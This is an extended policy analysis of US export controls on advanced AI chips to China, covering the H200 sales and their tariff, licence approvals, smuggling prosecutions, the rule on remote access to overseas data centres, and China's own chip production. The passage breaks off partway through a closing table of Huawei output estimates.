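On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese buyers could purchase Nvidia's H200 and that the US government would take 25% of the sales. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), McGuire notes that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A, a Chinese version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips that Trump had refused to allow. The H200 is therefore not worse than the B30A in every respect.

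Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had lobbied hard for the decision, according to *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026). Some Republicans in Congress were uneasy. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned in January that if Nvidia's chips were sold freely, China "would likely overtake us in the AI arms race" (Nextgov, *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200*, 2026).

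### How the two measures combine to collect 25%

The United States collects the 25% through the January tariff and the export rule that BIS issued the same week. Under the export rule, an H200 made in Taiwan passes through the United States on its way to Shanghai, and the importer pays the tariff when the chip arrives in the United States. The tariff's exemptions don't apply because they only cover uses within the United States. Under many other tariffs, the importer could reclaim 99% of the duty when the chip left for China, but this one allows no refund.

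Trump's tariff proclamation does not mention this route. If Trump intended the tariff to collect the 25%, that would be a novel use of Section 232, according to the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent's *Initial Section 232 Actions on Semiconductors, Critical Minerals Announced* (2026).

A 25% tariff can take less than a quarter of Nvidia's revenue from a sale. Suppose a Chinese company orders 10,000 H200s and Nvidia wants to keep $25,000 per chip, or $250 million in total, after paying the tariff. If Nvidia declares the chips at $25,000 each, it owes $62.5 million in tariffs and charges the buyer $312.5 million, so the government receives 20% of what the buyer pays.

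The tariff also depends on the declared value. US customs law normally values imports at the price paid when they were sold for export to the United States. For these chips, that might be the price Nvidia pays its manufacturers, which is far below what it charges customers. CCIA puts Nvidia's gross margin at 75% for its 2025 financial year. At that margin, the chips in this order would cost Nvidia $62.5 million.

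| Levy on an order that leaves Nvidia $250 million | Buyer pays | Government receives | Government's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% of revenue (the H20 deal) | $294.1m | $44.1m | 15% |
| 25% of revenue | $333.3m | $83.3m | 25% |
| 25% tariff on Nvidia's price before the levy | $312.5m | $62.5m | 20% |
| 25% tariff on Nvidia's costs | $265.6m | $15.6m | 6% |

The levy is unlikely to deter buyers, because an extra $50,000 in tariffs on eight H200 chips is small compared with the price of a server containing them. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking over 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for an eight-chip server, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

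### The constitutional objection

The US Constitution states that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The 15% share of H20 revenue was hard to reconcile with this clause, because the government would take a percentage of export sales as the price of a licence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also forbids charging a fee for processing a licence application. The government can charge exporters for a service, but in 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that a harbour charge on exports was an unconstitutional tax because it depended on the value of the cargo, not on the use of the port. A 15% share of revenue is open to the same objection because it also depends on the value of the goods.

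Collecting the 25% as a tariff gives the government a stronger defence against the claim that it is an unconstitutional tax on exports. The importer owes the tariff when the chips enter the country, whether or not they are later exported. An American cloud company that puts H200s in a small commercial data centre may have to pay it too. In 1904 the Supreme Court held that exported goods can still bear the ordinary taxes that apply to similar goods.

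A challenger would reply that the levy is in effect a tax on exports. The chips enter the United States only because BIS makes that a condition of selling them to China, most American uses are exempt, and Trump ruled out the usual refund. A court could agree if it looked at the practical effect, though it would see an import duty if it looked at the legal form. The practical argument seems strong to an outsider, but someone with standing has to bring the case. Nvidia is the obvious candidate because it pays the levy, yet it wanted these sales and needs BIS to approve more of them.

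### What the United States approved

By May 2026, BIS had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200, including Alibaba, Tencent and TikTok's owner ByteDance, but none had received any. In July, BIS approved more buyers for advanced Nvidia and AMD chips, including a unit of the telecoms company ZTE, according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

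Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that month that shipments had begun but were "trivial". His statement covered both mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

Mast published the licence figures on 19 November, using his powers under the Export Control Reform Act (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026)). Applicants had sought to sell 3.4 million chips to Chinese buyers, and BIS had approved 879,868, or about 26%, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). BIS approved them within six months (CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026)).

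The committee's records show that the limit varied by company, with 150,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba. Earlier press reports had put it at about 100,000 H200s per company. Tencent and Alibaba are both on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, the search company Baidu and the carmaker BYD. Inquisitr notes that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had approved their licences.

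The approvals were also contentious inside the government. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported in November that Kessler had pressed BIS staff over the preceding months to speed up H200 approvals, citing three anonymous people with knowledge of the matter. Two of them said he had told staff to approve some exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc. If they are right, the conditions in the January rule may have mattered less in practice than the rule's text suggests.

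### What China let in

An American licence allows Nvidia to sell a chip, but the buyer also needs Beijing's permission to bring it into the mainland. In July 2026 The Information reported that Chinese officials had told companies, including the AI developer DeepSeek, that they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train models, possibly fewer than 200,000 in total. Officials wanted companies to favour Chinese chips for inference, which would reserve much of the market for domestic suppliers.

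The first sizeable deliveries came in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s, according to the Financial Times report in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). For a company cleared to buy 100,000, that was a tenth of its allowance. Chinese regulators were approving imports case by case and required each company to keep most of its allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

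This condition leaves few places to put the other chips. BIS still presumes it will refuse licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies in most other countries, so a data centre in Malaysia is not an easy alternative. Hong Kong suits both governments better because it has its own customs border with the mainland, but American export law treats it as part of China. A licence for China can therefore cover chips kept there. Chinese regulators told companies they could send the processors to Hong Kong.

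Many chips seem not to have reached mainland China. Reuters reported in early November that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment. By then, several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, and small numbers had arrived through intermediaries.

The figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $25,000 each, that many chips would be worth $15 billion, over six times the licensed sales that Nvidia reported for the quarter. Kessler called shipments to Hong Kong trivial in July, so if the figure is right, nearly all of the chips have arrived since then. Nvidia or its distributors may still own many of them, in which case Nvidia would not yet have counted them as sales. The two anonymous sources behind the figure may also have overestimated. If all 600,000 passed through the United States at that declared value, importers have already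 paid $3.75 billion in tariffs that they cannot reclaim, even if Beijing never lets the chips in.

McGuire argued in December 2025 that China's refusal of the H20 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic" to win access to better chips. This seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Beijing kept restricting imports after the United States offered the H200. It may still be holding out for Blackwell chips. But Beijing has allowed some H200s for training while steering inference to Chinese chips, which looks more like a policy to protect domestic chip makers without stopping the work that most needs Nvidia's chips.

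Chinese companies have also ordered slower chips that comply with the export limits. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a combined list price of over $35 billion, or nearly $12,000 each. A card that needs no licence can go straight from Asia to China, so Nvidia would not owe the 25% tariff on it. The size of these orders suggests that demand for Nvidia's hardware remains strong, though some of the cards may not be delivered.

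### Why Nvidia stopped shipping

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, reported the $2.4 billion of licensed sales and told investors that the company was no longer shipping those products to China. The products belong to the Hopper family, which includes the H200. Nvidia left them out of its sales forecast. Kress did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

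Beijing's import limits are the most likely reason. Hundreds of thousands of chips are reportedly waiting in Hong Kong, so Nvidia would gain little by sending more, and each new shipment would incur another nonrefundable tariff.

Those limits had been in place for months, but Nvidia had still made $2.4 billion of sales. Politics in Washington may explain the timing of its decision to stop. Kress spoke the week after Huang resigned amid allegations about personal conduct, including a relationship with a suspected Chinese spy. The allegations had brought Nvidia's Chinese sales under closer scrutiny, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. Congress was considering tighter chip controls, and Nvidia's board had set up a national security committee. Harvey Jones, the company's new chair, acknowledged that national security was making "major changes in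 our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). These pressures would have made it harder to continue sales, but they don't prove that Nvidia stopped for political reasons.

### What three million H200s would have added

McGuire made the best-known estimate of what H200 sales could do for China. In his scenario, Nvidia exports 3 million H200s to China in 2026, about 9% of the AI computing power Nvidia produces that year. China's own factories could not make that much computing power in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance shared the chips equally, each would get 750,000, enough to build a data centre almost three times as powerful as the largest then operating, xAI's Colossus in Memphis.

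McGuire was showing what unrestricted sales might lead to. Licence applications covered 3.4 million chips, which suggests that his figure was close to what buyers wanted. But he wrote before BIS published its January rule, which limits Nvidia's H200 exports to China to half the number it ships to American customers. Nvidia made 4 to 5 million AI chips in 2025, about twice as many as in 2024, and roughly a fifth of the 2025 total were Hopper chips. Even if every AI chip from 2024 and every Hopper chip from 2025 had been an H200 for an American customer, the total would be about 3.2 million and China's limit 1.6 million. Exports to China could have reached 3 million only if American orders for the ageing H200 had surged.

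Actual deliveries were far smaller:

| Measure | H200s | Share of McGuire's 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Delivered to ByteDance and Tencent by August 2026 | about 20,000 | 0.7% |
| Implied by $2.4 billion of sales at $25,000 each | about 96,000 | 3% |
| Reportedly stored in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 | 20% |
| Approved by BIS, including AMD chips | 879,868 | 29% |

Training a model with 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in the AI Diffusion Rule, would take 10,000 H200s more than nine months at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. McGuire's 750,000 would take about four days if they could work together as efficiently, which is doubtful for so large a cluster.

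The chips in Hong Kong could still change this. 600,000 H200s have about the same total processing performance (TPP) as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026 under McGuire's main forecast. Beijing could give Chinese developers access to that computing power by admitting the chips to the mainland, or by letting companies install them in Hong Kong and use them remotely.

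## Smuggled chips and rented computing abroad

Chinese AI developers have gained access to controlled American chips without a licensed sale in two main ways. Smugglers have shipped chips to China through other countries, in breach of American law. Data centres outside China have also rented Chinese companies remote access to chips, which was generally legal until 19 November 2026. Renting may now provide more computing power than smuggling, although no reliable total exists for either.

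### How many chips smugglers have moved

Every estimate of smuggling starts from the small part of the trade that has been discovered. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median of 140,000. CNAS worked from press reports and other public evidence, then allowed for undiscovered deals. The range is very wide because that allowance is largely guesswork.

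In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the United States restricted the H20. It drew on sales contracts, company filings and interviews with people who had direct knowledge of the deals. An eight-chip B200 server was selling in China for about $490,000, so $1 billion would buy roughly 16,000 B200s. At that pace, about 65,000 would arrive in a year, with the combined 16-bit speed of about 150,000 H100s. This is close to the CNAS median, but the two figures cover different years, and the newspaper counted only deals it could document.

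Prosecutors' figures are firmer but cover only the schemes that investigators found:

| Court | Date | Hardware involved |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | February 2025 | Servers worth up to $390 million; three men charged with fraud |
| Florida | November 2025 | 400 A100s allegedly exported; officers stopped later shipments of H100s and H200s |
| Texas | December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, including attempted exports; a company and its owner pleaded guilty |
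| New York | March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a company in Southeast Asia; at least $510 million worth allegedly sent to China within weeks |

At $300,000 per eight-chip server, the $510 million in the New York case would correspond to about 13,600 chips. If the allegation is true, one scheme moved more chips in a few weeks of 2025 than the low end of the CNAS range for all of 2024.

### Huang's testimony to the Senate

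In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence that anyone was diverting its AI chips. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged smuggling to China.

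Huang blamed a supply chain too complicated to track, saying the chips went astray at "our customers' customers' customer". He said Nvidia had complied with export law and never knowingly diverted chips, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026).

Senators focused on Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang had had a relationship with one of its former executives. He testified that Nvidia's shipments to Megaspeed often sat in boxes for weeks or months before installation, and that Megaspeed had blocked some of Nvidia's attempts to inspect them. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a no-sale list. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating.

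The testimony confirms that smuggling happens but doesn't help estimate its scale. It also shows a weakness in relying on sellers to police their customers, since Nvidia could stop supplying Megaspeed but could not make it open the boxes. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, treated smuggling and renting as parts of one problem. He cited reports in his opening statement of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

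### Smuggling as a share of China's supply

The newsletter The Substrate has forecast that China would acquire computing power equal to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, with a 90% chance of a figure between 150,000 and 600,000. That would be enough to train about six models on the scale of xAI's Grok 4 at once. The forecast is broken down by source and does not include rented chips.

Its figure for the largest item, licensed H200s, now looks too high. Nvidia's reported sales to China imply only about 96,000 of them, as calculated in the previous section. A B300 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H200 at 16-bit precision, so those chips amount to about 42,000 B300-equivalents. The last column of the table uses that figure and keeps the others unchanged.

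| Source | Forecast share | Forecast (B300-equivalents) | With 96,000 H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | about 60% | 192,000 | 42,000 (25%) |
| Huawei Ascend chips made in China | about 25% | 80,000 | 80,000 (47%) |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | about 15% | 48,000 | 48,000 (28%) |
| **Total** | | **320,000** | **170,000** |

With fewer licensed chips, the share from illegal sources almost doubles. The true share could be higher, because buyers who could not get H200s legally had more reason to turn to smugglers. But if Beijing let in the 600,000 H200s reportedly stored in Hong Kong, they would add the equivalent of about 260,000 B300s, and smuggling would matter much less.

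ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts the supply of chips and estimates that China has accumulated roughly 2.8 million H100-equivalents. A companion article reaches the same total from the computing power needed to train and serve Chinese models.

The agreement between the two estimates gives only limited support to either. The second method finds at least 558,000 H100-equivalents in use, including a training cluster of 128,000, and assumes that China uses only 20% of its fleet at any time. This implies a fleet of 2.8 million, but at 40% the total would be 1.4 million. ChinaTalk bases the 20% on conversations and on the range that others have proposed. The first article claims accuracy only to within a factor of ten.

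### Why renting was lawful

American export law controls the movement of goods, software and technology. When a company in Shanghai rents a chip in a Malaysian data centre, only data crosses the border. BIS concluded in January 2009 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and it confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that a supplier would have needed a licence to ship to it.

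In May 2025 BIS warned that a provider might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese customer would train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but the warning did not affect ordinary commercial training.

Many in Washington doubted that BIS had the power to go further. On 12 January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate foreigners' use of controlled items over the internet or through cloud services, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*.

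### Who rented, and how much

Chinese companies were renting controlled chips soon after the first export limits. The speech-recognition company iFlytek, already on the Entity List, used Nvidia A100s through third parties, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*.

By late 2025 the practice had spread to the largest developers. In November the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in Southeast Asian data centres owned by non-Chinese companies. The same month, the Wall Street Journal described a cluster of about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta intended for INF Tech, a Shanghai company. In March 2026 the Journal reported that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. That project would have more 16-bit computing power than 80,000 H200s, four times the number that ByteDance and Tencent together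 had received in mainland China by August.

There is no public register of such contracts, so estimates of the total depend on assumptions about how much of the cloud Chinese customers use. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculated that even a modest share of American cloud computing could already be increasing China's AI compute by more than 60%. The reasoning fits in one line:

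increase = share of American cloud compute rented × (American cloud compute ÷ China's own compute)

If American cloud companies had 12 times as much compute as China, for example, Chinese companies could increase China's supply by 60% by renting 5% of it. This calculation is hypothetical and does not estimate how much Chinese companies have actually rented.

A customer that rents computing abroad can lose access if the owner ends the contract or a foreign government orders the owner to end it. The Chinese developer Moonshot reportedly expects longer gaps between its major models if it loses access to overseas chips altogether.

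### The May 2026 guidance

Chinese companies could legally rent computing power from foreign owners, but since November 2023 suppliers had needed a licence to sell chips to a Chinese company's own overseas data centre. For the most powerful chips, the AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into the same section of the regulations as its worldwide licence requirement. After the Trump administration decided in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, exporters could not be sure that the older requirement still applied.

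BIS answered a year later, on 31 May 2026. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* confirmed that the 2023 requirement still applied. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips had gone to Chinese subsidiaries during that year.

The guidance did not reverse those sales. "Bona fide" data-centre operators could keep using and servicing the chips they already had until BIS told them otherwise. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, points out that BIS did not define "bona fide". Chinese companies could also still rent computing from non-Chinese owners.

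### What the November rule counts as significant

BIS restricted computing rental in an interim final rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. Such rules apply immediately, before the agency has considered public comments. BIS (2026) says this rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

The rule does not declare cloud computing to be an export. It controls the chips instead. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if it knows that the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China, Macau or the other embargoed countries. The threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over the chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). In chips, that is not very much:

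| Chip | TPP per chip | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 759 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 56,000 | 215 |

Three of Nvidia's 72-chip B300 racks are enough to reach the limit. The Jakarta cluster would be about seven times the limit, and ByteDance's Malaysian project would be more than a hundred times the limit.

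A cluster at the threshold is much too small to train a leading model. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 759 H200s would take over ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. They could still serve many users or adapt an existing model, and BIS wants to control running advanced models as well as training them.

A low threshold also makes it harder to split a large project into small ones. BIS adds together "linked" data centres, which are joined by a network and share work and data as a unified whole. Two linked sites that each rent 400 H200s to Chinese customers together exceed the limit, though neither does alone. A developer that wanted 20,000 H200s would need at least 27 unlinked sites, and spreading a training run across them would probably count as linking them.

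### Who needs a licence

The chip's seller, a later reseller or the data centre can have this obligation. If a data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese developer above the threshold, its owner or operator must obtain a licence. BIS can require this because American export law treats a change in a chip's use or user within a foreign country as a transfer. Exporters also cannot rely on the usual exemption for foreign products with little American content.

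The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for an online shop or videos for a social network, because BIS considers them less of a threat. The exemption is valuable to ByteDance, whose TikTok app depends on recommendations.

The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The commerce secretary can add other countries. None of the prosecutions above involves Brazil, which may be on the list partly because TikTok has announced a very large data centre there. The rule also restores older licence requirements for other countries, including many in the Middle East.

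Companies with an American headquarters or ultimate parent do not need the five-country licence if the required reports are filed. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, writes that the American companies must file them monthly, while Morrison Foerster say that whoever exports or transfers the chips must file them. An American cloud company supplying its own data centre may fit both descriptions.

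The exclusion does not cover the remote-access control, as these invented cases illustrate:

| Data centre receiving the chips | Use | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| American company's, in Malaysia | No Chinese customers | No, subject to reports |
| Singaporean company's, in Malaysia | No Chinese customers | Yes, because of the country |
| American company's, in Malaysia | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
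| Japanese company's, in Japan | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese AI developer | Yes, because of the customer |
| Japanese company's, in Japan | 500 H200s for a Chinese AI developer | No |
| Japanese company's, in Japan | 1,000 H200s for a Chinese shop's recommendations | No |
| Chinese company's, in Japan | Any | Yes, under the 2023 requirement |

The rule does not appear to cover data centres inside the United States, since a domestic sale of chips is not an export. Wiley Rein conclude that BIS has narrowed its old position on cloud computing without abandoning it. The Remote Access Security Act would go further by covering remote use itself.

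### When each part takes effect

Accounts of the timing differ, partly because BIS dated its press release 15 November, filed the rule for public inspection on the 16th and published it on the 19th. The 90-day period applies only to data centres that were already serving Chinese customers.

| Provision | Date |
|---|---|
| Licences for new shipments, including to the five countries | 19 November 2026 |
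| End of conditional relief for shipments already on their way | 30 days later, about 19 December 2026 |
| End of public comments | 19 January 2027 |
| Deadline for existing data centres to obtain a licence | 90 days after the rule took effect, or 17 February 2027 |

An existing data centre that keeps serving its Chinese customers without a licence after the deadline will "face future export restrictions". This threat from BIS may be more effective than a fine, because a data centre that cannot buy the next generation of chips soon loses customers.

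### Objections and doubts about enforcement

The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that BIS makes "contestable" assertions about the legal status of operators' earlier projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Operators had relied on BIS's own 2009 and 2014 opinions when they signed contracts, and billions of dollars of hardware may be tied to those contracts. The firm also expects key issues in the comments to include the threshold and how linked sites are counted.

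Operators can fairly complain about the deadline too. BIS took up to six months to approve the H200 sales to China, and now many data centres may need an answer within three months. Operators must also investigate who owns their customers, directly and indirectly. An operator running 800 H200s for the overseas branch of a Chinese bank faces the same procedure as one training a leading model. BIS offers case-by-case review in response, but its value depends on how quickly and consistently officials decide.

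The five countries object instead to unequal treatment. A Malaysian cloud company with no Chinese customers needs a licence for chips that a nearby American competitor can import without one. Malaysia and Singapore can also point to their own enforcement. Since July 2025 Malaysia has required a permit to export American AI chips, and Singapore brought its fraud case before most of the American prosecutions. The United States replies that chips still got through. Washington can also inspect and punish an American parent company more easily, although that does not remove the American competitor's commercial advantage.

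It is less certain that BIS can enforce the rule. In 2025 it had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia, according to CNAS, and an annual budget of about $191 million, less than a tenth of the value of the servers in the New York case. Rental is also harder to check than smuggling, because an inspector can count the chips in a building but cannot see who is using them or whether a cluster declared as running recommendation systems is training a language model.

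There is also doubt about how committed BIS is to enforcing the rule, which it may not have wanted. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never before seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

Supporters of the rule, including John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, see it as closing loopholes that China had exploited for years, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026). They also have a good practical argument, since few data centres can supply tens of thousands of advanced chips, and those that can are large, visible businesses that need more chips from Nvidia. So the rule will probably work better against large projects like ByteDance's in Malaysia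 than against many small rentals.

BIS can also press other governments to help stop evasion. It has threatened to tighten chip licensing for countries that tolerate it and to restrict their exports to the United States. Malaysia and Thailand sell the United States large amounts of electronics, so losing some of that trade could cost them more than losing Chinese cloud customers.

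## China's own AI chip production

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make about 1.5 million of them in 2026, which together will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's output. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limits the number of chips Huawei can make more than anything else. Each chip's speed depends more on lithography, where Dutch, Japanese and American export controls keep Chinese factories well behind TSMC.

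### Lithography machines

Lithography machines can print finer patterns when they use light with a shorter wavelength. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm), compared with 193 nm for the deep ultraviolet (DUV) light in older machines. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship an EUV machine to China. Since September 2023 ASML has also needed a Dutch licence to export its better DUV machines, and a year later the government extended the requirement to two older models. Japan has required licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023, including advanced DUV machines and tools for cleaning, coating and etching wafers.

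The United States restricted exports of chipmaking machines to advanced Chinese factories in October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the rules a year later. In December 2024 the United States extended them to more foreign-made machines, but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which have their own controls.

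China's leading foundry, Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), makes its most advanced chips with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. SMIC prints the finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and creates more chances for error. Its best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre. TSMC's N3P, which Nvidia uses for its Rubin chips, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep this two-to-one lead until 2030.

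China is trying to build its own EUV machines. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites reports that former ASML engineers have assembled one in a secure laboratory in Shenzhen, using parts from older ASML machines. ASML needed almost two decades to get from its first prototype to volume production, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to be ready until after 2030.

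### Factory yield

Yield is the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random across a wafer, so a large die is more likely to contain one:

yield = e^(−defects per unit area × die area)

Epoch AI illustrates this with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%. That implies about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. At the same defect rate, larger dies do much worse:

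| Die | Area (mm²) | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei phone processor | 137 | 70% |
| Ascend 950 (2026), each of two dies | about 400 | 35% |
| Ascend 910C (2025), each of two dies | about 665 | 18% |
| Near the largest size a machine can print | 800 | 12% |

This probably explains why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, even though the smaller dies made it slower than the 910C. TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, whereas the 950 depends much more on SMIC.

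Export rules affect yield indirectly. Since October 2022, Americans have needed a licence to support advanced chip production in China, so SMIC can't rely on American toolmakers' engineers to tune and repair its most advanced lines.

SMIC can make up for a low yield by processing more wafers. A 300 mm wafer holds about 143 dies of 400 square millimetres. If 35% of them work, that is enough for 25 Ascend 950s, which use two each. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. One month's production at that capacity would supply the processor dies for 1.5 million Ascends. SMIC also has to use some of this capacity for phone processors and other companies' chips, but even with poor yields, SMIC doesn't seem to be the main limit on Huawei's output.

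### High-bandwidth memory

In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) required a licence for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre. Every HBM stack then in production exceeded that limit, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Because the control covers only memory sold on its own, a Chinese company can receive advanced HBM inside a licensed H200 but can't buy the same memory for a Huawei chip.

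Chinese companies stocked up before the rule took effect. Epoch AI estimates that they had accumulated about 13 million stacks, mostly from Samsung, and expects Huawei to use up its remaining share in 2026.

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest memory maker, is the main hope for a domestic replacement. The lack of EUV machines is less of a problem for memory than for processors. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* notes that Micron relied on DUV until its recent 1β generation of memory. CXMT also faces the difficult task of stacking memory dies and connecting them vertically with few failures.

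Accounts of CXMT's progress conflict. Digital Today cites industry sources who say CXMT plans to devote 60,000 of its 300,000 wafers a month to HBM and begin mass production of HBM3, which Nvidia adopted in 2022, by the end of 2026. Epoch AI uses a forecast of only 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT had not yet placed orders for mass production, despite an original target of the first half of 2026. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping HBM under its own name without saying who had made it.

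If Downing is right, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei may be too high, because it includes 240,000 chips with HBM from CXMT and a smaller company, XMC. Without those chips, Huawei's computing power for the year would be about 14% lower.

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage by designing a chip that doesn't need HBM. The Ascend 950PR appears to use memory similar to that in phones, with a bandwidth of 1,600 GB/s, less than half the H100's. Huawei intends it for processing a user's prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic but relatively little memory traffic. Huawei saves HBM for the 950DT, a version for generating the answer, which requires repeatedly reading the whole model from memory.

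### Packaging

Export controls are weakest at the packaging step. Epoch AI found that the United States controls some tools for making the vertical connections through stacked dies, but that most machines for aligning and bonding dies need no licence. China also has large, experienced packaging companies, such as JCET.

Huawei plans to use this strength to make up for weak lithography. Its LogicFolding technique stacks one layer of processor circuits on another to fit more transistors into the same area. Huawei says its first folded phone chip, in 2026, has 54% more transistors per square millimetre than its predecessor. AI chips are harder to stack because they are much larger and hotter, and a stack fails if either die is defective. At the defect rate in the table above, only about 1% of stacks made from untested 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Huawei doesn't plan a folded Ascend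 until 2030, about two years after Nvidia expects to ship stacked chips with denser circuits.

### What Chinese companies produce

Analysts usually convert chips into H100-equivalents before comparing companies. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of Nvidia's H100. The Ascend 950 performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so each 950 counts as 0.51 of an H100. The 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so Epoch AI compares its 16-bit speed with the H100's.

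Applied to Epoch AI's estimates for 2026, the conversion gives:

| Chips | Units | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
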